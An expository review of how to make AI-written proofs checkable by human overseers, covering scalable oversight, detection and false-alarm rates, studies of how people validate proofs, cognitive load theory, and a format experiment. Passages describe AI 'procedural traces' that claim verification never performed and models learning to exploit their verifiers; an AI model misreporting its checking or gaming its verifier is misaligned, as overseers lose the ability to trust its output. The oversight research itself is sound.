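# Designing AI-generated arguments and proofs that human overseers can check

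## What it means to be able to check an argument

AI systems now write mathematical proofs and long technical arguments that most of the people responsible for them could not have written. The overseer is the person who must decide whether to accept each one. How well they decide depends on their knowledge and time, but also on how much the argument spells out, in what order, and with what help for the reader. Work on this question comes from education research, mathematicians' advice on writing, and AI safety research on scalable oversight, which studies methods that let a weaker judge evaluate the output of a more capable AI system. Its definition in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) emphasizes cases where the task or the model exceeds the human judge's abilities.

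That case is now routine in mathematics, where by late 2026 models produce proofs faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI posted a large collection of results from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew the three because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, looked at the collection four days after its release.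 They report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate and that 14 further proofs had needed repairs, which they regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Readers also can't always check a paper on its own, since the 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release.

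Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper in the release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal version could have issues. The mathematician Tao (2026) had forecast the resulting backlog in August in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, expecting proofs to pile up faster than anyone could verify them, and verified proofs to pile up faster than anyone could write them up readably.

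### Correct, understood, believed

An argument is correct if its steps lead from its premises to its conclusion. Its correctness doesn't depend on whether anybody reads it, and is separate from the truth of its conclusion. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes and outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision.

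A reader understands an argument when they can say why each step holds and how the steps together give the result. An argument can be correct without anyone understanding it in this sense. Tao points to dozens of AI-generated proofs submitted to an online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have no expert who has volunteered to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly complains that the October manuscripts, as a collection, lack the usual evidence of intellectual narrative and understanding. Conversely, a reader can grasp the plan of a proof and explain it well to a colleague without noticing that a minus sign should be a plus.

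People can believe a claim that is wrong or that they don't understand. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and does not profess to know that the October results are true before studying them. Deference means accepting an AI system's answer because of its source, without checking it. It is often sensible, and most people rely on it for most of mathematics, but a reader who defers would accept a wrong answer from the same source just as readily.

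To check an argument, an overseer must be someone who would have noticed an error if the argument had contained one. Accepting a correct proof is poor evidence of this ability, because a reader who worked through every line and a reader who skipped to the end both accept it. To tell these readers apart, an experimenter has to give them some incorrect arguments.

### Legibility, and how it differs from an account of the model's reasoning

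Legibility is how well people can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by reading them. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied it alongside checkability, the same property measured with a particular verifier, in their case a smaller language model. Checkability has two conditions. Completeness holds when the system produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness holds when the verifier rejects incorrect solutions, including ones an adversary wrote to be convincing. Both conditions are needed because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting any correct solution by accepting everything. The strict version, defined for a formal game between the system and the verifier, requires both conditions to hold for every problem and every adversary of the same model class.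 No person or model could meet that standard outside formal mathematics, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for high rates of completeness and soundness against a limited set of attacks.

A model's solutions can become harder for people to check as they become more accurate. The same researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging its work.

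The solutions in that experiment were chains of thought, the intermediate working that a language model writes out before its final answer. A chain of thought can be legible without being a record of how the model reached that answer. Suppose a student guesses a formula from a few small cases and then proves it by induction. A reader can check the proof completely, even though it contains no trace of the guessing. An honest account of the guessing would be a better record of the student's thinking but would leave the reader with almost nothing to check. Kirchner and colleagues therefore distinguish legibility from explainability, which they treat as an account of the model's reasoning, whether right or wrong, and note that either can occur without the other.

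An overseer may mistake an AI system's claim to have checked its work for evidence that the work is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines "procedural traces", which are accounts attached to an AI system's answer that claim the system broke the task down, cross-checked sources and verified its recommendation. Such a trace need not reflect anything the model did. The sentence "I verified step 4" doesn't help an overseer check step 4, but a derivation of that step would, even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

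### Measuring how well someone checks

Suppose an overseer reads 100 solutions, 10 of them wrong, and rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Right solutions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong solutions that the overseer rejects, here 6 in 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right solutions that the overseer rejects, here 9 in 90, or 10%. (Usage varies between papers. Kirchner and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, while Chen and colleagues count rejection as the positive response.) Before checking, 10% of the solutions were wrong. Of the 85 that the overseer accepted, 4 are wrong, about 4.7%. Checking therefore roughly halved the error rate, but the overseer also rejected nine right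 solutions.

Neither rate is enough to rank two overseers, because anyone can raise their detection rate by rejecting more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates skill from strictness, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. The theory assumes that every solution arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Wrong solutions arouse more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the overseer rejects whatever lies above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

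d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a proportion p of the area lies. In the example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5. An overseer who could not tell right solutions from wrong ones would have a d′ of 0. Shown a right and a wrong solution side by side, an overseer with a d′ of 1.5 would identify the wrong one about 86 times in 100. The formula gives no finite value when a rate is 0 or 1, which happens often in tests with few errors. The usual correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total, which leaves d′ in this example at about 1.5.

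Suppose the same overseer becomes more suspicious but no more perceptive. To catch 9 of the 10 wrong solutions at the same d′, the overseer must reject 40% of the right ones, 36 out of 90. Only one error then gets through among 55 acceptances. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. In the standard analysis, the best policy is to reject a solution when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong solution as from a right one. β is the ratio of right to wrong solutions in the batch, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in judging a right solution to the stakes in judging a wrong one. With nine right solutions to every wrong one and equal stakes, β is 9. The overseer's original threshold corresponds to a β of about 2.2, which would suit someone for whom a missed error matters about four times as much as a false alarm. The stricter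 threshold would suit someone for whom it matters about twenty times as much. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives priority to avoiding false alarms. Its system, OSVerify, is designed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing very few valid ones, so that good candidates still reach the experts.

Raw accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides these choices and can mislead. The first overseer judges 87 of the 100 solutions correctly, but someone who accepted all of them unread would score 90. If instead 9 of every 10 solutions are wrong, someone who rejects them all unread scores 90%, while the overseer's accuracy falls to 63%. The overseer now accepts 36 wrong solutions and 9 right ones, so 80% of the accepted solutions are wrong, although the detection and false-alarm rates have not changed. This is the base-rate problem, and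 an overseer seldom knows the base rate, which depends on how much filtering took place beforehand. By Constantin's account, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published on 372. An overseer who received an attempt at every problem would probably have faced a much higher share of wrong solutions.

Any report of how well someone checks arguments should include both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because one alone can mislead, as Chen and colleagues show. They had five language models act as overseers of restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They varied how detailed a trace came with the recommendation and whether each customer review shown as evidence was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. The pooled detection rate was 99.3% with no trace and 100% with the most elaborate one, so a test that counted only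 the errors caught would have recorded a slight gain. But in the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the trace grew more detailed. The overseers were not people, and the review that exposed each error was always in view, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a human reader would fare with a well-hidden flaw.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

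Scalable oversight depends on people being able to judge work that they could not have produced. Kirchner and colleagues describe the claim that discrimination is easier than generation as the central hypothesis behind many of its methods. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists have extended the idea with interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover to confirm the result of a computation too large for the verifier to run. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops such protocols for AI oversight, but its verifier has a complete description of the computation and lacks only the power to carry it out. The paper leaves open the case in which nobody can describe how to do the task.

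A research proof in ordinary prose can't be checked with anything as simple as a single multiplication. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness there is hard to establish without expert review. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues more generally that oversight needs little competence where a quick check exists, but full competence for unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, where people are most tempted to rely on AI. Polished prose also makes errors harder to notice by removing surface cues. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the developers of a benchmark for finding errors in mathematics papers, observes that problems in AI-assisted papers are harder to spot on the surface.

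Checking can also fail because the author has learned what the checker misses. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) asks for verifiers that are sound, easy to run, and robust against a system trained to exploit them, and argues that these exist only for formal matters such as proof-checking programs, program execution and the rules of games. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) warns that even in formal matters, a program may have checked a different statement from the one the author makes in words. The argument in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* may be too strong when applied to people, because its main evidence concerns optimisation against a fixed, learned scoring model, which is far heavier pressure than a few dozen proofs put on a human reader. But a model that learns from many thousands of human verdicts is in much the same position as one that learns from a scoring model.

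Whether an argument can be checked also depends on the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. They suspected that a verifier can be too limited to verify at all, but could not rule out poor tuning as the cause.

Other AI systems can do some of the reading, and the volume of output makes it hard to avoid using them. How much they help depends on whether they miss the same errors as the author. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that checkers which share the author's failure modes can make the share of verified work look stable while undetected errors grow. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives an example involving a conjecture that the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer posed in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6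 Pro drafted a proof, and its coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify, which also runs on frontier models but separates the search for errors from their confirmation, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the draft, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error, which broke the proof.

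## How people read proofs and which errors they miss

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, teachers needed to know whether people can tell a good proof from a bad one. Researchers in mathematics education call this judgment "proof validation". They study it by giving readers short arguments, some of them wrong, and recording what the readers decide and how.

### Students judging short proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each spent about an hour on four arguments by earlier students, all offered as proofs that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Only one of the four is a proof. On first reading, the students gave the right verdict 15 times out of 32, which Selden and Selden put at about the level of guessing. That is a little harsh, because it counts nine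 "unsure" answers as failures. When the students gave a definite verdict, they were right 15 times out of 23. They rejected 10 of the 24 wrong arguments (42%) at first, and 18 of the 24 after rereading all four together. Nobody rejected the correct argument in the final round.

The interviewer, who also taught the course, never told the students which arguments were right but did ask questions such as where a symbol had come from. Some of the improvement probably came from these hints.

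In an experiment by Alcock and Weber (2005), 13 mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, reports that six rejected it, but only two for a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting rejections alone would therefore overstate how many students found the error.

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) was the first direct comparison of students with experts. Inglis and Alcock showed six short arguments to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University, while cameras in the screen tracked where each person looked. Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 cases, and the students in 26 of 54 (48%). Seven of the 18 students (39%) also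 rejected the argument that Selden and Selden regard as a correct proof. Those two rates give the students a d′ of about 0.2, barely better than chance, although the 39% is based on a single argument.

On short proofs, how readers use their time matters more than how long they take. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, cite a 2009 study in which Weber found that students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument. Some accepted an argument that had not fully convinced them, or even one in which they had found a logical flaw. But the mathematicians at Loughborough did not take significantly longer than the students, and the published figures work out at roughly two minutes per argument for both groups.

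### How an expert reads

Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while judging eight arguments in number theory, including the four from the earlier interviews. Seven of them began by working out what kind of proof the argument was meant to be and whether its assumptions were legitimate for that kind. One read the assumption that n² is odd and looked ahead to make sure that the even case appeared too. Another rejected an argument at its second line because it assumed the conclusion.

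Several of these mathematicians said they first read through a proof quickly for the big picture, but the eye-tracking data contradict this. At Loughborough, the mathematicians spent half of their reading time before first looking at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed no such scan. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, also found no skimming when experts read research papers. Both sets of findings can be true if experts check the plan during ordinary reading, since the opening lines of a proof usually reveal its assumptions.

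After checking the plan, the reader checks the individual steps. Each step needs a warrant, the reason it follows from earlier lines, and proofs often omit it. The reader has to notice that a warrant is needed, work out what it is and decide whether it is true. Suppose a proof moves from "there are finitely many primes of this form" to "list them as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ". The missing warrant is that any finite collection can be listed, and omitting it is harmless. A move from "n × n = 3x" to "3 divides n" needs the fact that a prime which divides a product must divide one of its factors. That fact is true, but the theorem depends almost entirely on it. Other checks are closer to recognition than to reasoning. *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought* (Selden and Selden, 2000) gives the example of a mathematician reading "Let x be a number" in a proof and judging whether x is new at that point.

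When readers infer warrants, their eyes move back and forth between lines. Inglis and Alcock found that mathematicians' eyes jumped between lines about 79 times per argument and students' about 53 times, with most of the extra jumps between neighbouring lines. In one nine-line argument, mathematicians looked from a line to the one before it and back again 14.9 more times where a step needed a warrant than where it did not. For students, the difference was 5.0. These counts are weaker evidence of a search for warrants than they appear, because six of the eight steps needed a warrant. If the counts are raw totals, a group that looked back more often at every step would also show a bigger difference.

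When a step isn't obvious, experts test it. Weber recorded 225 occasions when a mathematician read a claim that was open to judgment. The mathematicians accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not settle 6. They accepted the other 77 after some work: 15 by constructing a small proof, 33 by an informal argument, 19 by looking at examples alone, and 10 in other ways. One mathematician checked whether a number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 can be a perfect square. Squaring 5, 6, 7 and 8 gave remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and after one more trial the mathematician was satisfied that it can't. Examples like these would not pass as a proof, but the mathematicians said they could tell from their knowledge of numbers when such a shortcut was safe.

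The students at Loughborough spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about the same number of seconds on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, where an author states the assumptions, what follows from what, and whether a claim covers every case or only some. A reader who checks only the algebra can find every line correct and still miss that the proof is of the wrong theorem.

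### Which errors get through

The table shows how many readers accepted each kind of faulty argument in the eye-tracking study, and how many students did so on first reading in the 2003 interviews.

| Error | Students, eye-tracking (of 18) | Students, interviews (of 8) | Mathematicians, eye-tracking (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves the converse | 11 | 4, and 2 unsure | 0 |
| Faulty overall structure, with algebra errors | 9 | 3, and 1 unsure | 0 |
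| Relies on a false statement | 8 | not tested | 0 |
| Moves between true statements without justification | 4 | 1, and 3 unsure | 5 |

The faulty proof is meant to show that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. It sets n = 3m near the start and squares it, so its algebra is sound but proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too. One student in the interviews called it the easiest of the four proofs to understand. Only two of the eight students said that it proved the converse, and they were the two who had proved the theorem themselves beforehand.

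The argument with the faulty structure splits into odd and even cases, and the odd case assumes that n² is a multiple of 3 and ends by concluding the same thing. Most of the interviewed students focused on the garbled algebra in between, which does not affect whether the case reaches the right conclusion. The argument with the false statement is about primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The statement is that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

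Each row rests on one argument, and 11, 9 and 8 out of 18 are too close to rank with any confidence. Students accepted the unjustified step noticeably less often than the other errors, probably because a missing step confuses readers and confusion makes them suspicious. Selden and Selden observed that students treated the feeling of understanding as a sign of correctness. Relying on that feeling helps students notice gaps tolerably well, but it doesn't help them notice a proof of the converse, which reads smoothly.

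But some invalid steps don't feel like gaps. One example is "the terms of this sequence keep increasing, so they grow without limit". Both halves are true for the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, but the inference is invalid, because the terms of ½, ⅔, ¾, … also keep increasing and never reach 1. To catch this error, a reader has to state the warrant as a general rule and look for an exception. According to Weber, the experiment with 13 students showed that most students do not infer and check warrants at all.

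### Where mathematicians disagree

The five mathematicians who accepted the unjustified step may have noticed the gap. All eight of Weber's participants saw which fact about primes would fill it, yet five called the argument invalid, two called it valid and one declined to say. They disagreed about what the author could take for granted because they were unsure whether students on that course were allowed to use the fact.

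Of the 12 mathematicians at Loughborough, seven accepted the proof that Selden and Selden consider correct, five accepted the one with the unjustified step, and six accepted a derivation of the integral of 1/x. Some objections concerned style, such as ingredients in the wrong order. Others were mathematical, and one mathematician complained that the derivation doesn't make clear how the exponential function and the logarithm are defined, so a reader can't tell whether it is circular. Inglis and Alcock could not determine whether mathematicians disagreed because some missed flaws or because they applied different standards. Standards can also depend on who wrote the proof. Six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's.

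An overseer who is asked whether a proof is valid also needs to know which results the proof may use without argument and how large a gap is acceptable. Unclear standards make it difficult for experimenters to calculate a detection rate, because a reader who rejects an argument with a fillable gap may be applying a stricter standard rather than raising a false alarm.

### Preparation and self-knowledge

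*How Do We Read Formal Claims?* (Ahmad, Karas and colleagues, 2023) found that more prepared students were not measurably better at checking proofs. In the study, 34 computer science students at the University of Michigan each read seven proofs about algorithms, such as binary search, alongside the algorithm and a diagram. They then chose among four answers about what, if anything, was wrong. Students counted as more prepared if they had taken more than four theory courses and had found the mistake in a screening proof. These 16 students averaged 34.8% correct and the other 18 averaged 32.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The more prepared students also spent longer on the text of the proofs, about 67 seconds against 46.

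Ahmad and colleagues report an effect size of 0.007 standard deviations, but their published averages imply about 0.14. Both are small, though with only 34 people the study can't rule out a moderate benefit from preparation.

The better performers switched their gaze more often between the proof, the algorithm, the diagram and the other material on screen, much as the mathematicians moved between lines. Neither study shows that moving the eyes more would make anyone a better checker. The eye movements may just be a result of checking one thing against another.

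The students' ratings of their own experience and of the tasks' difficulty did not predict their scores. Paying more attention to the algorithm was one of the two changes they most often said they would make next time, but time spent on it had no detectable relation to accuracy. The undergraduates in the 2003 interviews said they checked proofs carefully line by line, but their verdicts did not bear this out, and the mathematicians were wrong about their skimming. An overseer's claim to have read a proof carefully is therefore poor evidence that they would have caught an error in it.

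### Lack of ability or lack of attention

Students might miss errors because they can't follow the logic, or because they can but don't make the effort. Hodds and colleagues favour the second explanation, and several findings support it. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) cites research in which some students admitted missing that an argument proved the converse because they had not read the theorem first. Many undergraduates also believe they should be able to understand a proof within 15 minutes and without working out extra justifications. At Loughborough, students too looked back more at steps that needed a warrant, which suggests they sensed where the difficulty was.

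The interviews suggest that whether closer reading helps depends on the error. After prompting and rereading, the number of students who rejected the proof of the converse rose from two to seven out of eight. To catch that error, a reader only has to compare the proof's assumptions and conclusion with the theorem, and needs no further knowledge of numbers. For the argument with the faulty structure and garbled algebra, the number rose only from four to five. Closer reading is also not enough when a reader lacks the knowledge to supply a warrant or think of a counterexample. The better-prepared students in Michigan spent extra time on the text, but it did not help them.

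When readers miss errors through inattention, the remedy is to direct their reading, for instance by setting the theorem beside the proof's first and last lines or by training them to explain each step. Simply telling them to check may achieve little, since *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences in eye movements between people reading to judge a proof and people reading to understand it. When readers miss errors because they lack knowledge, either the author has to state the warrants, so that readers need only judge them, or someone better qualified has to check the proof. Inglis and Alcock warn that readers who have nothing left to infer may engage less with the text.

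### From students to professional overseers

Like first-year students, overseers of AI-written proofs often read mathematics that they could not have produced. The closest parallel in these studies is an expert reading outside their own field. None of Weber's eight mathematicians specialised in number theory. When they read a correct 20-line proof about odd perfect numbers, four accepted it and the other four could not establish whether one of its claims was justified. One mathematician said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably just believe a published proof.

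The error rates do not carry over to overseers. At least half of the arguments in the 2003 and 2012 studies were faulty, and the readers knew they were judging them, whereas an overseer may read dozens of sound proofs before meeting a bad one. The students worked alone, with nothing at stake and no computer to test claims, which probably made them worse than a professional would be. But most of the faulty arguments were clumsy student work of fewer than ten lines. The mathematicians' perfect score on the clear errors is therefore weak evidence of how they would do with a fluent 60-page proof whose one bad inference depends on a definition 40 pages earlier.

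## How layout affects the effort of checking

When an inference depends on a definition 40 pages earlier, the reader has to keep the inference in mind while going back to find the definition. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller introduced in the 1980s, explains why this takes extra effort and predicts which layouts reduce that effort.

### Working memory and interacting elements

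Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Sweller (1994), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, puts its capacity at no more than a few items. People get round this limit by using what they know to group many items into one. A fluent reader takes in a word as a single item, while a child learning to read has to put it together from its letters.

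A step is hard when the reader must consider many items at once, which Sweller calls element interactivity. He counts five elements for a beginner learning to turn a/b = c into a = cb. The beginner multiplies the left side by b, does the same on the right, writes the new equation ab/b = cb, cancels the b's on the left, and arrives at a = cb. None of these makes much sense without the others. For someone who has used algebra for years, the whole procedure is one element. A line of a proof that overloads one overseer can therefore be effortless for another.

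Sweller divides the load on working memory into two parts. Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on how many elements interact for a given reader. Extraneous load comes from the way an author presents the material. Learning suffers when the total exceeds the reader's capacity, so a poor layout should do little harm when the material is easy. People can learn the commands of a word processor one at a time, so Sweller expects it to matter little whether a manual prints its explanations on the pictures of the screen or beside them. By contrast, students learning to program a machine that moves along two axes must keep both axes in mind to understand a diagonal movement. These students did far better when the text was inside the diagrams than when it was separate.

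On this account, an argument made up of 200 unconnected facts is long but not difficult, and rearranging them would make checking only slightly easier. Layout should matter most where an inference combines several earlier results.

### What the theory predicts for AI-written arguments

Sweller's example of the split-attention effect is a geometry solution printed below its diagram. The solution is unintelligible without the diagram, so the student has to combine the two mentally. In many experiments, students learned faster and scored higher when each statement appeared next to the angle it described. A line such as "by Lemma 3 and equation (7)" in an AI-written proof splits the reader's attention in the same way. Sweller's theory predicts that readers would check the line more easily if it restated Lemma 3.

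The redundancy effect limits this advice. In a 1991 experiment, students studied the flow of blood through the heart from a fully labelled diagram, with or without sentences that described the same flow. The diagram alone worked better, because the other students spent effort on text that added nothing. AI systems often write redundantly too. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that many models give an answer, explain it and then repeat the answer.

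Restating an earlier lemma helps readers who have forgotten it but is redundant for those who remember it. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) describes a general pattern called the expertise-reversal effect, in which help that benefits novices, such as fully worked solutions, becomes less useful as people learn more and eventually holds them back. A single version of an AI-written argument is therefore unlikely to suit both a specialist and a non-expert overseer. The theory favours spelling out every step for the non-expert and leaving out the routine ones for the specialist.

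All these effects come from experiments on learning, which usually measure success by a later test. Checking is a different task, and the redundancy effect in particular may not carry over to it. A second calculation by another method may expose an error by giving a different result, although simply repeating an answer gives a checker nothing new.

### Whether the kinds of load can be measured separately

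Researchers dispute whether anyone can measure intrinsic and extraneous load separately. When a reader rates a text as hard, the rating covers both, and Sweller observes that the distinction makes no difference to the learner. *Element Interactivity and Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load* (Sweller, 2010) made the distinction harder to draw by proposing that interacting elements cause extraneous load as well as intrinsic load. Telling the two apart then requires judging which elements belong to the task.

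Kalyuga (2011) reports that most descriptions of the theory at that time included a third kind of load, germane load, which is the effort that goes into learning itself. The 1998 version of the theory added germane load to the total and held that it filled the capacity freed by a better layout. A better layout would then leave the total unchanged, but many studies had found that the total fell. Sweller and his co-authors now treat germane load as the share of working memory that a learner devotes to the material, rather than as a separate load.

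These revisions make the theory hard to refute. Students who practised on more varied problems reported a higher load and yet learned more, which Sweller and colleagues admit seemed at first to contradict all the earlier effects. The revised theory accounts for this result by classing the extra load as productive. If a layout that reduces effort and a layout that increases it can both count as successes, a designer can't use the theory to choose between them in advance. Sweller and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the early experiments didn't measure load and took better test results as support for the theory. They report that researchers have since developed instruments for measuring each kind of load. The theory is most useful to an overseer as a source of layouts to try. Detection and false-alarm rates then show whether a layout works, whether or not the theory correctly explains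 why.

### One wrong solution in three layouts

A small example shows what layout can and can't do. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, illustrate their formats with a question about a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. How many square feet is it? Suppose an AI system answers with this paragraph:

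> The floor is 10 tiles wide and each tile is 6 inches, so the width is 60. It is 20 tiles long, so the length is 120. Multiplying these gives 7,200. Since there are 12 inches in a foot, the area is 7,200 ÷ 12 = 600 square feet.

The right answer is 50, because a square foot contains 12 × 12 = 144 square inches, and 7,200 ÷ 144 = 50. Here is the same wrong solution as labelled steps with units:

1. Width: 10 tiles × 6 in/tile = 60 in
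2. Length: 20 tiles × 6 in/tile = 120 in
3. Area: 60 in × 120 in = 7,200 in²
4. Area in square feet: 7,200 in² ÷ 12 in/ft = 600 ft²

A dependency graph joins each result to the quantities it came from:

```
10 tiles  ─┐
           × → width 60 in ───┐
6 in/tile ─┘                  │
                              × → area 7,200 in² ─┐
20 tiles  ─┐                  │                   ÷ → 600 ft²
           × → length 120 in ─┘                   │
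6 in/tile ─┘                            12 in/ft ─┘
```

The error is in the final division. The table lists what a reader has to bring together to judge that step, assuming the arithmetic takes no effort.

| What the reader needs | Paragraph | Labelled steps | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 is the width times the length | look back | not needed | not needed |
| Both were in inches | look back | not needed | not needed |
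| So 7,200 is in square inches | work out | printed | printed |
| 12 is the number of inches in a foot | printed | printed | printed |
| The result should be in square feet | printed | printed | printed |
| A square foot is 144 square inches | supply | supply | supply |
| Elements to combine | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Elements not printed at that step | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The improvement comes from the units. If the graph's boxes held bare numbers, the reader would still have to go back to the start of the chain, as with the paragraph. The units also let a reader who doesn't know that a square foot contains 144 square inches catch the error, because dividing square inches by inches per foot does not give square feet. The arrows add nothing here, since each step uses the results just before it. They would help more in a longer argument whose ninth step relied on the second and the fifth.

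None of the three layouts supplies the fact that a square foot is 144 square inches, so a reader who believes it is 12 and doesn't check the units will accept all three versions. The author could avoid the need for this fact by first converting the sides to 5 feet and 10 feet, which gives an area of 50 square feet. In the theory's terms, this reduces the intrinsic load because it changes the argument itself. Printing this solution next to the original would also expose the error, since the area can't be both 600 and 50 square feet.

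The totals of 6 and 4 are estimates because, as Sweller stresses, counting elements requires assuming what the reader already knows. To a professional tiler, for example, the whole conversion is probably a single element.

### An experiment with four formats

Zhou and colleagues tested whether such changes help people find errors. Their sample was 125 undergraduates at two American universities, after they excluded four whose times suggested guessing or distraction. Each student checked ten solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They had no time limit. Nine solutions contained an error, each of a different type, such as a wrong unit conversion, a missing step or an invented fact.

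The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. The baseline was ordinary text in paragraphs. The other three put the problem and a short summary of its quantities in a left panel and the solution in a right panel, gave each variable its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the solution. The solution appeared as text divided into steps, as pseudo-code, or as a graph.

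| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Participants judged more accurately and were better at finding the faulty step with each interactive format than with plain text, although the improvement in verdicts was barely significant for interactive text (p = 0.047). Verdicts did not differ significantly between the three interactive formats, so the experiment doesn't show that a graph is better than well-arranged text. The time participants took did not differ significantly between any two formats. The largest gap was 6.8 seconds, while times within each format had a standard deviation of about 40 seconds.

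Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten unread would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. This base-rate problem makes the percentage of correct verdicts hard to interpret. The graph group could have scored its 85.6% by catching 84% of the errors and accepting every correct solution, or by catching 95% of the errors and rejecting every correct solution. Because each student saw only one correct solution, there were about 31 chances per format to observe a false alarm, too few to tell whether the interactive formats made students better at spotting errors or just more likely to reject any solution.

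The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because rejecting solutions indiscriminately can't explain the rise in accuracy from 66% to 85%. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who rejected everything and named steps at random would be right at most about a quarter of the time.

The cause of the rise is much less clear, because the interactive formats changed several things at once. Based on the split-attention effect, keeping the problem in view should help. Based on the redundancy effect, a summary that repeats the problem's numbers should hinder students who can already follow the problem. Showing one step at a time, as the interactive text and graph formats did, could help or hinder. Sweller and his co-authors warn that information burdens memory when it disappears from view, but they add that control over the pace eases the burden. The coloured highlights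 may have guided readers to the right quantities, though highlighting can also raise trust in wrong answers. Interactive text kept the solution in words and still improved on plain text by 7 points, so some of the benefit probably comes from features that all three interactive formats share.

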